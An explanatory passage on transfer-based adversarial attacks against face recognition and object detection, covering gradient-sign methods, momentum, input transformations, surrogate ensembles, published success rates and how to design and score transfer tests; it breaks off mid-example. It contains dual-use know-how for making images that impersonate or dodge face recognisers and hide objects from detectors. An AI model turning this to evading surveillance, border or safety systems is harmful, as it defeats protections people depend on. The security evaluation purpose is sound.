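# Transfer-based adversarial attacks on face recognition and object detection

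## Background: adversarial examples, surrogate models and the two kinds of system

In a transfer-based adversarial attack, the attacker alters an image until it fools their own machine-learning model, then presents the same image to a different model, the target, which often fails too. Researchers developed the technique on image classifiers, which assign a single label to a whole image. They later adapted it to face recognition, which decides whether two images show the same person, and to object detection, which locates and names the things in a scene. Phone locks, border gates, surveillance cameras and driver-assistance systems depend on one or the other, so the people responsible for them need to know how well such attacks transfer between models.

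An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that models misclassify such images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the deliberate change. Most laboratory work keeps the change small by setting a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), the most that any pixel value may change on the scale of 0 to 255. A common choice is 16, about 6% of the scale.

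The attacker makes adversarial examples on a surrogate model, which they know completely, including its parameters. They then try the finished examples on a victim model, which plays no part in making them. Transferability is how often examples made on the surrogate also fool the victim. The attack success rate (ASR) measures this as the share of adversarial examples that achieve the stated goal on the victim. The goal is any wrong answer in an untargeted attack and one particular wrong answer in a targeted attack.

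### Attacking with and without queries

An attack is white-box if the attacker has full access to the victim model's parameters and black-box if not. The US standards agency NIST (2025) adds a grey-box category for attackers with partial knowledge, such as those who know the architecture but not the parameters, or who have data distributed like the victim model's training data.

One of the two kinds of black-box attack is the query attack, which sends images to the victim model and adjusts them based on its output. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) divides query attacks into score-based attacks, which use the victim's output probabilities, and decision-based attacks, which use only its top label, both with a limited number of queries. ZOO, a well-known score-based attack described in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), estimates the victim's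 gradient by finite differences, which means changing the input slightly and measuring how the score changes. According to *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (2024), query attacks need thousands of interactions with the victim, which makes them slow and easy to notice when used against a deployed system.

A transfer attacker sends nothing to the victim model until the adversarial example is finished, so the operator has no series of unusual queries to notice or block. But the attacker also gets no feedback while making the example, so success depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the victim.

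Some attacks combine queries with transfer. An early one queried the victim for labels, trained a substitute on them and then attacked the substitute. Because its transfer step depends on queries, it fails a strict test for transfer attacks. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) argues that a true transfer attacker has neither access to the victim nor prior knowledge of it, and finds that a large body of published work breaks this rule and so misstates the threat. For example, the usual laboratory pairing of two classifiers trained on the same public image collection is closer to NIST's grey box than to a black box.

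### Three update rules

Nearly every method in the field builds on three short formulas that share some notation. Let $x$ be the original image, $y$ its correct label and $x^{adv}$ the adversarial example. The surrogate's loss, $J(x,y)$, grows as the surrogate's answer gets worse. It is usually the cross-entropy, which here equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives to the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x J(x,y)$ has one entry per pixel value, which measures how fast the loss rises as that value rises. One backward pass through the network computes all the entries. The function $\mathrm{sign}(\cdot)$ replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0, according to whether it is positive, negative or zero.

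Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

Every pixel value moves by the whole budget in whichever direction hurts the surrogate. With ε = 16, a value of 120 becomes 136 or 104. (It stays put in the rare case where the gradient is exactly zero.)

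Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, to explain why such a small change can have such a large effect. If the model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $m$, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. No input changes by more than ε, but the shift grows with the number of inputs, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Random noise does not build up in this way because its contributions cancel on average. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them.

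Kurakin and his co-authors turned the single step into many small ones. They called the result the basic iterative method; most later papers call it I-FGSM:

$$x^{adv}_0 = x, \qquad x^{adv}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t,y)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, $x^{adv}_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, and α is the step size. $\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}$ keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and within the range 0 to 255. The attacker recomputes the gradient at each new image, whereas FGSM takes a single step of size ε using the gradient at the original image. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 20 steps when ε is 16.

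The momentum version, MI-FGSM, comes from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It keeps a running total $g_t$ of past gradients, starting from $g_0 = 0$, and steps in the direction of the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t,y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t,y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x^{adv}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}$$

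The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. Dividing by it puts the gradients of different steps on one scale, since their raw sizes vary a lot. Setting μ = 0 gives I-FGSM, while μ = 1 adds up all the normalised gradients so far. Transfer peaked near μ = 1 when Dong's team tried values from 0 to 2. The usual step size is α = ε/T, where $T$ is the total number of steps, so a pixel that moves the same way at every step just reaches the limit ε.

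### Why a long run on one model overfits

Taking more steps makes an attack stronger on the surrogate but, without momentum, weaker on other models. With Inception-v3, a 2015 image classifier, as the surrogate and a budget of 16, the momentum paper reports that FGSM fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of 1,000 images and I-FGSM on all of them. On Inception-v4, which the attack had not used, FGSM succeeded on 28.2% of images and I-FGSM on only 22.8%. MI-FGSM reached 48.8% there and still fooled the surrogate every time. The paper also tested one to ten steps and found that I-FGSM's success on three unseen networks fell gradually as the steps increased, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. The experiment does not show how momentum fares in runs much longer than ten steps.

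Dong and colleagues suggest thinking of the attack as a form of training in which the attacker fits the pixels, with the surrogate as the training data and the victim as the test data. A long optimisation against one surrogate is then like fitting a model to a single training example. Networks trained for the same task have similar decision boundaries around a given picture, but each also has its own pockets of error, and an attack that greedily increases the loss easily ends up in one of them. The resulting image fools the surrogate but not another network, which lacks that pocket.

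Earlier measurements fit this account. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five large classifiers trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The gradients of different models were close to orthogonal, meaning that they pointed in unrelated directions, yet the decision boundaries lined up well. The near-orthogonal gradients are hard to reconcile with the linear explanation of transfer, which relied on perturbations aligning with weights that different models share. They also suggest why following one model's gradient more closely does so little to improve an attack on another model.

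Some of the gain from momentum may come from a larger total change to the image rather than a better direction, a possibility the momentum paper mentions. Steadier steps push more pixels to the edge of the budget, which increases the total change even though the cap per pixel is the same.

Overfitting is only part of the problem. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, proved an upper bound on how badly an adversarial example can do on victim models drawn from some population. The bound depends on how well the example fools the surrogates, how sharply that success falls under small disturbances, and how much the surrogates differ from the victims. A better optimiser can improve the first two, but the attacker can reduce the mismatch between surrogates and victims only by choosing different surrogates.

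### Varying the image and varying the model

An attacker can try to reduce overfitting to the surrogate model by varying either the input image or the model itself.

Input transformation varies the picture. Before each gradient computation the attacker alters the current image in a way that ought not to change its content, so that the perturbation has to work on many versions. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, write the whole family as one objective:

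$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_T\,\big[\ell\big(f_s(T(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\big] \quad \text{subject to } \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here δ is the perturbation, $f_s$ is the surrogate, $\ell$ is its loss, and $\mathbb{E}_T$ is an average over random transformations $T$. The condition on the right prevents any entry of δ from exceeding ε. Averaging over transformations is the same idea as data augmentation in ordinary training, where engineers crop and flip photographs to stop a model from memorising them.

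In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) randomly resized the image during the attack. At each step, with probability 0.5, they enlarged the 299-pixel-wide image to a random width below 330 pixels and placed it at random in a 330-pixel square padded with zeros. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 15, this raised I-FGSM's success rate on Inception-v4 from 14.8% to 35.5%, and adding momentum raised it to 63.9%. Success on the surrogate stayed at 99.9%. Transforming the image at every step improved transfer further but reduced success on the surrogate somewhat, because the surrogate then never processed the original image.

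*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) optimises one perturbation to work on every copy of the image shifted by up to ten pixels in each direction. Doing this directly would take 441 gradients per step. But convolutional networks respond almost identically to an image and a slightly shifted copy, so the gradients are almost identical too. The method therefore computes one gradient and averages shifted copies of it, which amounts to blurring the gradient with a fixed kernel. It was designed for attacking defended models, which tend to rely on different regions of the image from ordinary ones. The best attack in the paper fooled eight such defences 82% of the time on average.

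In an ensemble attack, the attacker optimises one image against several surrogates at once. Liu's team introduced this method because targeted examples made on a single model almost never made another model output the chosen label, whereas a large proportion of those made on an ensemble did. The momentum paper later compared ways of combining the models and got the best results by averaging their logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. With Inception-v3 held out as the victim and three other networks as surrogates, MI-FGSM succeeded 87.9% of the time, compared with 69.8% using the best single surrogate. For I-FGSM, which lacks momentum, the ensemble raised the success rate from 37.8% with the best single surrogate to 72.1%.

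### What the 2026 benchmark measured

Papers from different years use different images, networks and settings, so their figures cannot be compared directly. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (February 2026) reran more than a hundred attacks under the same conditions. They took 1,000 ImageNet-style images, made the adversarial examples on ResNet-50 unless an attack required something else, and allowed a budget of 16/255, which is 16 on the scale used here. Untargeted attacks ran for ten steps of 1.6. The team then tested the examples on other convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and on vision transformers, which cut it into patches and relate the patches to one another.

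The table gives success rates in per cent for some of Wang and colleagues' untargeted attacks. ResNet-50 is the surrogate, so its column shows white-box results, while the other three columns show transfer results. ViT is a vision transformer.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
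| MI-FGSM with shifting | 97.8 | 57.9 | 38.9 | 15.3 |
| MI-FGSM with random resizing | 98.7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 |

I-FGSM clearly overfits, with a near-perfect success rate on the surrogate but only 17.7% on Inception-v3. Adding momentum doubles the Inception-v3 rate. GRA, the gradient relevance attack, reaches 81.9% by averaging gradients from several points around the current image and shrinking the update where the gradient's sign keeps flipping. MEF looks for images whose neighbours also fool the surrogate, which is the flatness that Zheng's bound requires, and OPS combines many image transformations with random disturbances. These stronger attacks compute many gradients where I-FGSM computes one, so the rows differ in computation as well as in method.

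An attack's success rate on the surrogate predicts almost nothing about its success rate on other models. Seven of the eight attacks in the table score above 97% on the surrogate, but they range from 7.5% to 90.6% on ViT. Withstanding I-FGSM from a single surrogate is very weak evidence that a system is robust.

The choice of victim matters as much. Shifting raises success by only 1.5 percentage points over plain MI-FGSM on Inception-v3, but it raises success from 13.3% to 32.3% against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model before classification. Ensembles also help across architectures, though most attacks still fail. Four convolutional surrogates together fooled ViT 32.2% of the time, compared with 14.5% for ResNet-50 alone.

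Targeted attacks remain much harder than untargeted ones. DeCoWA, which warps the image elastically, made Inception-v3 misclassify 94.2% of images when any wrong label counted as success. When the attack had to produce a chosen label, it succeeded on only 15.3%, even with 300 steps instead of ten.

The benchmark sorts all these methods into six classes:

- Gradient-based attacks change how each step computes or accumulates the gradient, as MI-FGSM, GRA and MEF do.
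- Input transformation-based attacks compute the gradient on altered copies of the image.
- Attacks with an advanced objective function replace the cross-entropy loss, mostly with a measure of how far the surrogate's internal features move.
- Generation-based attacks train a separate network that outputs the adversarial example or the perturbation directly.
- Model-related attacks modify the surrogate itself, either by retraining it or by changing how signals and gradients pass through it.
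- Ensemble-based attacks use several surrogates, or several variants of one.

An attacker can combine methods from different classes, such as a transformation with momentum and an ensemble, so Wang's team warns against ranking one class against another.

### How a face recogniser works

A classifier takes an image and outputs a label. A face recogniser works in several stages, only one of which is the neural network that most attacks target.

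A face recognition system begins with a face detector, which finds each face in the photograph and usually marks a few landmarks, such as the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then crops the face and aligns it by rotating, scaling and shifting the crop so that the landmarks fall on fixed positions. The result is a small standard image, commonly 112 by 112 pixels.

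The recognition network turns this image into an embedding, a vector of typically 512 numbers. Training adjusts the network so that photographs of one person give vectors that point in nearly the same direction, while vectors for different people point in different directions. A recogniser can therefore handle people who were absent from its training data, and enrolling someone new only requires storing their embedding.

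To compare two faces with embeddings $a$ and $b$, the system computes a similarity score, most often the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The score is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the score reaches a threshold, the system reports a match. In verification, as at a passport gate, the system compares a face with one claimed identity. In identification, it searches a gallery of enrolled people for the closest match.

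The operator chooses the threshold by running the recogniser on many pairs of different people and finding the value that gives an acceptable false acceptance rate (FAR), the share of these pairs that the system wrongly accepts as matches. At a FAR of 0.1%, the system accepts one such pair in a thousand. A stricter threshold accepts fewer strangers but rejects more genuine users. An attacker tries to raise the similarity score so that a face matches a chosen other person (impersonation), or lower it so that the face no longer matches the person it belongs to (dodging).

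### How an object detector works

An object detector has to handle an unknown number of objects at once. For each one, it outputs a rectangle called a bounding box, a class such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score.

The first part of a detector is the backbone, a network much like a classifier without its last layer. It converts the image into feature maps, which are coarse grids of numbers whose cells each describe one region of the picture. The detector uses these maps to produce candidate boxes, often thousands of them. It gives each candidate a score for every class, and many designs add an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object. The detector then drops candidates whose confidence falls below a threshold.

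Usually several of the remaining boxes surround the same object, and non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box of that class that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the next most confident remaining box. The measure of overlap is intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and separate ones 0, and a typical cut-off for deletion is around 0.5.

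Detectors come in three main families. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO series, predict boxes and scores for every position of the grid in a single pass, which makes them fast enough for live video. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first run a small network that proposes regions likely to contain an object. A second network then uses each region's features to classify it and adjust its box. Transformer-based detectors, such as DETR, start from a fixed number of learned slots, 100 in the original design. Each slot gathers information from the entire image and outputs either one object or "no object". Training assigns each real object to exactly one slot, so DETR needs no non-maximum suppression.

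Some recent YOLO versions have no separate objectness score, and some have also dropped non-maximum suppression. An attack that suppresses objectness scores or overloads non-maximum suppression depends on the detector having that stage, so anyone testing a detector should check which of these stages it has.

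## How face recognition and object detection differ from image classification

Counting successful attacks is simple in a classification benchmark such as that of Wang and colleagues, because each image has one correct label and the surrogate and victim models assign labels from the same list. Two face recognisers don't share a list of labels, and a detector outputs many predictions for one image, so attacks on these systems need a different loss and a different way to count successes.

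### Faces: no label to attack

Although a face recogniser has to handle people who were absent from its training data, it does have a list of labels during training, because the network then ends in a classification head with one set of weights for each training person. Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, write the probability that the head gives to person $y$ as

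$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{W_y^{T}\phi(x) + b_y}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{W_j^{T}\phi(x) + b_j}}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$, $C$ is the number of people in the training set, and $W_j$ and $b_j$ are the weights and bias for person $j$. The deployed system uses only $\phi(x)$, not the head. Developers often release face models without the head.

Without the classification head, an attacker cannot compute the cross-entropy loss that FGSM and its successors increase. Even with it, the attacker could only steer a face towards someone in the training set. CASIA-WebFace, a widely used training set, contains 10,575 celebrities, and the person the attacker wants to impersonate is probably not one of them. Attackers therefore usually target the similarity score directly, raising it for impersonation and lowering it for dodging. Zhong and Deng found that attacks on the embedding also transfer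 better than attacks based on the training labels.

Embeddings complicate transfer because two models' embeddings can't be compared coordinate by coordinate. Rotating all of a model's embeddings together would leave every cosine score unchanged, so a given coordinate need not mean the same thing in two models. An adversarial example that matches the target's embedding in the surrogate transfers only if the same change to the image also brings the two faces' embeddings close together in the victim. This requires both networks to respond to similar features of the face.

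### Faces: a threshold that the operator sets

A transfer attacker cannot measure the victim model's similarity score or the threshold its operator has set. Crossing the surrogate's threshold does not guarantee that the attack will fool the victim, so it makes sense to keep optimizing until the score is well past that threshold.

Suppose a recogniser gives an altered face a similarity score of 0.35 against the person the attacker wants to impersonate. The attack succeeds if the operator's threshold is 0.3 and fails if it is 0.4. A dodging attack, in which the altered face scores 0.35 against the attacker's own identity, fails at 0.3 and succeeds at 0.4. A published success rate therefore means little without the false accept rate (FAR) used to set the threshold, and an operator who raises the threshold to stop impersonators makes dodging easier.

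An attack can achieve dodging without impersonation, or impersonation without dodging. A face that no longer matches its owner may match nobody. A face can also match someone else and still match its owner. If the embeddings of two people are perpendicular, a vector halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so a recogniser with a threshold of 0.4 would match it to both. Dodging resembles an untargeted attack, since the embedding can move in any direction away from the owner's, while impersonation resembles a targeted one. Targeted attacks on classifiers transfer much worse than untargeted ones, which suggests that impersonation should be harder, but the threshold also affects how hard each goal is. When the system searches a gallery, an impersonator's image usually has to match the target more closely than it matches anyone else in the gallery, and a dodger's image must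 not match any enrolled photograph of the dodger.

### Faces: models with less in common

The classifiers in most transfer experiments learned the same labels from the same ImageNet photographs. Face recognisers vary much more, and Zhong and Deng name three sources of variation:

- **Training data.** VGGFace2 has 3.31 million images of 9,131 people, while IMDb-Face has 1.7 million images of about 59,000.
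- **Loss function.** Some losses act on distances between embeddings. Others, such as ArcFace, modify the classification loss so that each face must fit its own identity by a clear margin.
- **Architecture.** Designs range from deep residual networks to MobileNet, a compact network that suits phones.

Zhong and Deng argue that this variety makes transfer harder when the attacker knows nothing about the victim. In Zheng's bound, it increases the mismatch between surrogate and victim. Laboratory tests may still understate the mismatch because public face datasets draw heavily on celebrity photographs, so two models with nominally different training sets may have learned from many of the same people.

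### Detection: every overlapping box has to fail

YOLOv3 divides a 416-pixel-wide image into three grids with 13, 26 and 52 cells per side. It predicts three boxes for each cell, which makes 10,647 candidates, and several of them usually cover the same object. Lowering the score of the best box alone achieves nothing. The next-best box, which non-maximum suppression would otherwise have deleted as a duplicate, simply takes its place. To hide an object, the attack has to satisfy

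$$\max_{i \in B}\, s_i(x^{adv}) < c$$

where $B$ is the set of candidate boxes that cover the object, $s_i$ is the confidence score of box $i$, and $c$ is the detector's confidence threshold.

A detector still reports an object if a single candidate box for it scores above the threshold, so an attack that hides the object has to suppress every such box. An attacker can build this condition into the loss on the surrogate. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (Bayer, Becker et al., 2024) does so by minimising the highest score among all the boxes. Another approach is to attack more boxes at once. DAG, introduced in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017), raises the overlap limit in the proposal stage of Faster R-CNN to 0.90, which keeps most near-duplicate boxes. It then pushes every proposal that contains an object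 towards a random wrong label. But the victim produces its own set of candidate boxes, and an attack computed on the surrogate may miss some of them.

Inventing an object is less demanding, since one false box above the threshold is enough. An attacker may also want to change an object's label while leaving its box in place. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, measure success differently for each goal:

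- For hiding, they count the share of originally detected objects that no longer have a sufficiently overlapping box.
- For inventing, they count the share of images in which the detector reports more objects than before.
- For relabelling, they count the share of objects that keep their box but receive the chosen wrong label.

All three kinds of error can lower mAP, so a tester cannot tell from a fall in mAP which one occurred. The kind of error can also change in transfer. Chow's team used SSD300, a one-stage detector, to alter an image so that a person and a bicycle would go undetected. SSD512, the same design with a larger input, also missed both objects. A version of YOLOv3 made mistakes on the image too, but not the intended ones.

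### Detection: different scores and the influence of context

Detectors also differ in which score an attacker has to lower. Bayer and colleagues needed three versions of their loss to cover 28 recent detectors. For YOLOv7, they minimised the highest objectness score. For YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLO-NAS and the transformer-based RT-DETR, they minimised the highest class score. YOLOv10 has two sets of outputs, so they minimised the sum of the highest class scores from both. A perturbation that lowers objectness on YOLOv7 will hide an object from YOLOv8 only if it also lowers YOLOv8's class scores.

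Three of the four attacks that Chow and colleagues compared (DAG, RAP and UEA) use the region proposal network, so an attacker needs a two-stage surrogate to generate them. The attacker can then try the resulting images on any detector, but RAP works mainly by disabling the proposal stage, which one-stage detectors lack.

A detector's score for an object also depends partly on its surroundings. Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021) argue that this makes detectors harder to attack than classifiers, and they designed an attack that accounts for which objects usually appear together. If a perturbation covers only a car, the road around it is still evidence for a car, though detectors differ in how much they rely on it. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* that Faster R-CNN withstands local perturbations better than YOLOv4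 partly because its features draw on a smaller area of the image.

### The gaps between surrogate and victim detectors

Chow's team distinguished transfer between models from transfer between input resolutions, and divided the former into changes of backbone and changes of detection algorithm. Nguyen and colleagues add training data, which gives four gaps that an example may have to cross:

- **Backbone:** the victim uses the same detection algorithm with a different feature network.
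- **Detection algorithm:** the victim finds objects by a different method, as when an example goes from SSD to YOLO or to Faster R-CNN.
- **Input resolution:** the victim processes the image at a different size.
- **Training data:** the victim learned from a different dataset.

Nguyen and colleagues treat transfer between models with different backbones, resolutions or training data as evidence of a grey-box attack, and call an attack black-box only if the algorithm differs. A deployed victim model may differ from the surrogate in all four respects, but experiments often change one at a time.

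Chow and colleagues measured three of the gaps with their own attack, TOG, on the PASCAL VOC photographs. Untargeted TOG is essentially I-FGSM with the detector's full training loss in place of cross-entropy. It cut the mAP of every surrogate below 3% with ten steps and a budget of about 8.

Changing the detector's backbone removed most of the attack's effect. Adversarial examples made on YOLOv3 with its usual Darknet-53 backbone reduced the mAP of a version with MobileNet from 71.8% to 60.1%, while examples made on the MobileNet version itself reduced it to 0.4%. Sharing a backbone did not help transfer much when the detection algorithm changed. Faster R-CNN and SSD300 both used VGG16, yet examples from Faster R-CNN lowered SSD300's mAP by only 0.3 percentage points. UEA, which attacks backbone features directly, transferred far better, but its largest pixel change was about 11 times that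 of TOG. UEA also worked at least as well on the YOLOv3 detectors, which have other backbones, so the shared VGG16 probably does not explain its success.

TOG remained more effective when the resolution changed, particularly when it increased. Examples made for Faster R-CNN at 600 pixels reduced its mAP to 2.6% at that size and 3.9% at 800 pixels. At 300 pixels the attack was much weaker, with an mAP of 50.2% compared with 65.3% for unaltered images. Chow's team attribute the difference to the fine detail lost when an image shrinks. RAP was much more sensitive to resizing, with an mAP of 4.8% at 600 pixels but over 50% at every other size. All these tests used nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies pixel values without blending them, because it preserved the perturbations best. A system that blends pixels when resizing may weaken the attack further.

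TOG does not use momentum, input transformations or an ensemble, so its results are a poor guide to the most an attacker could achieve across these gaps.

### Shared training data, shared weaknesses

The DAG experiments tested transfer between two Faster R-CNN detectors with the same architecture but different training data. One was trained on the PASCAL VOC 2007 images, and the other on the 2007 and 2012 images together. Adversarial examples made on the second detector reduced the first's mAP from 58.7% to 13.1%. This is strong transfer, but the second detector's training set included all of the first's.

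In *An Empirical Study on Cross-Data Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors*, Staff, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained Darknet-based detectors on datasets that overlapped by different amounts. They then used the TOG attack to make adversarial examples on one detector and tested them on another. The more training data two detectors shared, the better the attack transferred between them. Detectors seem to get some of their weaknesses from their training data, in addition to any that come from their design.

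A larger experiment on ships suggests the same thing. In *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025) trained six YOLO models on every combination of three maritime datasets, producing 42 detectors. They used each one to attack all 42, with a version of TOG that makes detectors report ships that aren't there. Surrogates trained on all three datasets cut the victims' mAP by an average of 11.2% of its original value, compared with 9.4% for surrogates trained on one. But when surrogate and victim had no dataset in common, surrogates trained on two datasets were not significantly better than those trained on one (p = 0.22), so the extra datasets seem to have helped mainly by making it more likely that surrogate and victim shared training data.

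The size of the overlap effect is harder to establish. Attacks built on surrogates trained only on ABOships-PLUS, a dataset of mostly small vessels, cut mAP by an average of 13.5% across all victims but by only 2.2% across victims that shared no data with the surrogates. Excluding the overlapping pairs also excluded the white-box attacks and every victim trained on ABOships-PLUS. Those victims were the easiest to disrupt, which Manasut and colleagues attribute to small ships blending into the background. Some of the difference between the two averages therefore reflects how easy those victims were to disrupt rather than shared data.

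Testing a detector with a surrogate trained on the same public dataset is demanding, and probably overstates what an attacker without that data could do. But if the operator trained the detector on public data, an attacker can use the same data.

| | Image classification | Face recognition | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | One label from a fixed list | An embedding, which the system compares with others | Boxes, each with a class and a confidence score |
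| Attacker's goal | Any wrong label, or a chosen one | Impersonation or dodging | Hide, invent or relabel objects |
| Success measure | Share of images with a wrong or chosen label | Share of face pairs that end up on the wrong side of the threshold, at a stated FAR | Fall in mAP, or share of objects or images with the intended error |
| Main obstacle to transfer | Overfitting to the surrogate | Different training people, losses and architectures, and an unknown threshold | Many overlapping boxes, which each detector family scores differently |

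## Setting up a transfer test and counting success

Testing a face recogniser or an object detector against transferred examples involves seven decisions, best made in this order: the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge, the surrogate and victim models, the images, the perturbation budget, the measure of success and the controls. It is better to settle them all before trying any finished example on the victim, because a tester who adjusts the attack after seeing the victim's outputs has begun to run a query attack.

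### The attacker's goal and knowledge

The attack goal to test depends on what the system is for. The operator of a passport gate mostly worries about impersonation, while a shop that searches camera footage for banned visitors mostly worries about dodging. An attack on an object detector can aim to hide, invent or relabel objects.

The attacker's knowledge determines which surrogates are fair. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines four levels of knowledge: nothing, the training set, the architecture, or both. It tests each level on five face recognisers that choose among 100 enrolled people. The attack was PGD, a close relative of I-FGSM, with a budget of 8, and any wrong identity counted as success. If the attacker did not know the architecture, the surrogate was an ensemble of the other four networks. The table gives success rates in per cent on 100 test photographs.

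| Victim | Nothing known | Training set known | Architecture known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 40 | 51 | 93 | 94 |
| FaceNet | 83 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| ArcFace18 | 87 | 92 | 97 | 100 |
| ArcFace50 | 87 | 90 | 81 | 99 |
| ArcFace101 | 81 | 78 | 86 | 96 |

Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture helps an attacker much more than knowing the training data. Their set-up probably exaggerates the difference, because they made each recogniser by fine-tuning a published, pre-trained network. A surrogate with the victim's architecture therefore probably started from the same pre-trained weights as the victim. An attacker who knew only the architecture would not have those weights.

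The attacker who was assumed to know nothing also had two advantages. The surrogates were trained on different photographs of the same 100 people. And three of the five victim models are ArcFace networks of different sizes, so the ensemble used against each one included the other two. VGGFace and FaceNet had no other version of themselves in the ensembles used against them. VGGFace was the hardest to fool, but FaceNet still failed 83% of the time.

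### Keeping surrogate and victim apart

Before running a test, it helps to list everything the surrogate and victim share: pre-trained weights, training images, the people in those images, architecture and loss function. An operator can run one test with a surrogate that shares a lot with the victim and another with one that shares almost nothing, as long as they report the results separately.

Test images can also overlap with the training data. Zhong and Deng took the faces to alter from MS-Celeb-1M and the faces to impersonate from VGGFace2, and used both collections to train some of their models. When they compared training sets, attacks made with surrogates trained on VGGFace2 transferred best. This may be partly because those surrogates had already learned the faces being impersonated, but the experiment can't confirm that or rule it out.

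Most attacks have settings that need tuning, such as the number of steps or the strength of a transformation. These are best tuned on an extra victim model that is left out of the final results.

### Choosing images and a budget

Zhong and Deng paired each of 100 source faces with each of 100 target faces, which gave 10,000 pairs. Each face appears in 100 of the pairs, so a face that is unusually easy to imitate affects all 100. The result is therefore less certain than one from 10,000 unrelated pairs. For a given number of pairs, a test that uses more people gives a more certain result.

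When testing patches on a detector, the position and size of the patch matter as much as the choice of scenes. Bayer and colleagues put every patch at the centre of the object's true box, with sides 0.75 times the box's shorter side. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) uses 0.5 times the shorter side. On a person whose box measures 100 by 250 pixels, the first rule covers 22.5% of the box and the second covers 10%. The 2026 study also fixes the random seed for patch placement, so two sets of test images differ only in the pattern printed on the patches.

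Published budgets for whole-image changes vary. Wang and colleagues allow 16, Zhong and Deng allow 10, and the FACESEC tests used 8. Success rates at different budgets can't be compared directly, so it is safer to test several budgets and plot success against them. The plot will show whether a system resists attacks at 4 but fails abruptly by 8, or weakens gradually to the same final figure.

### Faces: counting matches at a stated FAR

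Zhong and Deng set each model's threshold at a FAR of 0.1% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test set of 6,000 face pairs. Half of the pairs show different people, so a FAR of 0.1% allows three false matches, and the threshold depends on a few pairs of strangers who look unusually alike. LFW is too small for stricter settings. At a FAR of 0.001%, a tester would expect one false match in 100,000 pairs of different people and would need perhaps a million such pairs to set the threshold with any confidence.

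For impersonation, the attack success rate at threshold τ is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } s_i < \tau \text{ and } s_i^{adv} \ge \tau}{\text{number of pairs with } s_i < \tau}$$

where $s_i$ is the victim's similarity score for pair $i$ before the attack and $s_i^{adv}$ is its score afterwards. Pairs that already matched drop out, because the attacker had nothing to do. For dodging, the inequalities reverse, and the pairs to drop are those in which the system already failed to recognise the person.

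Suppose we have ten pairs of different people and a victim model whose threshold is 0.30 at a FAR of 0.1% and 0.40 at a FAR of 0.001%.

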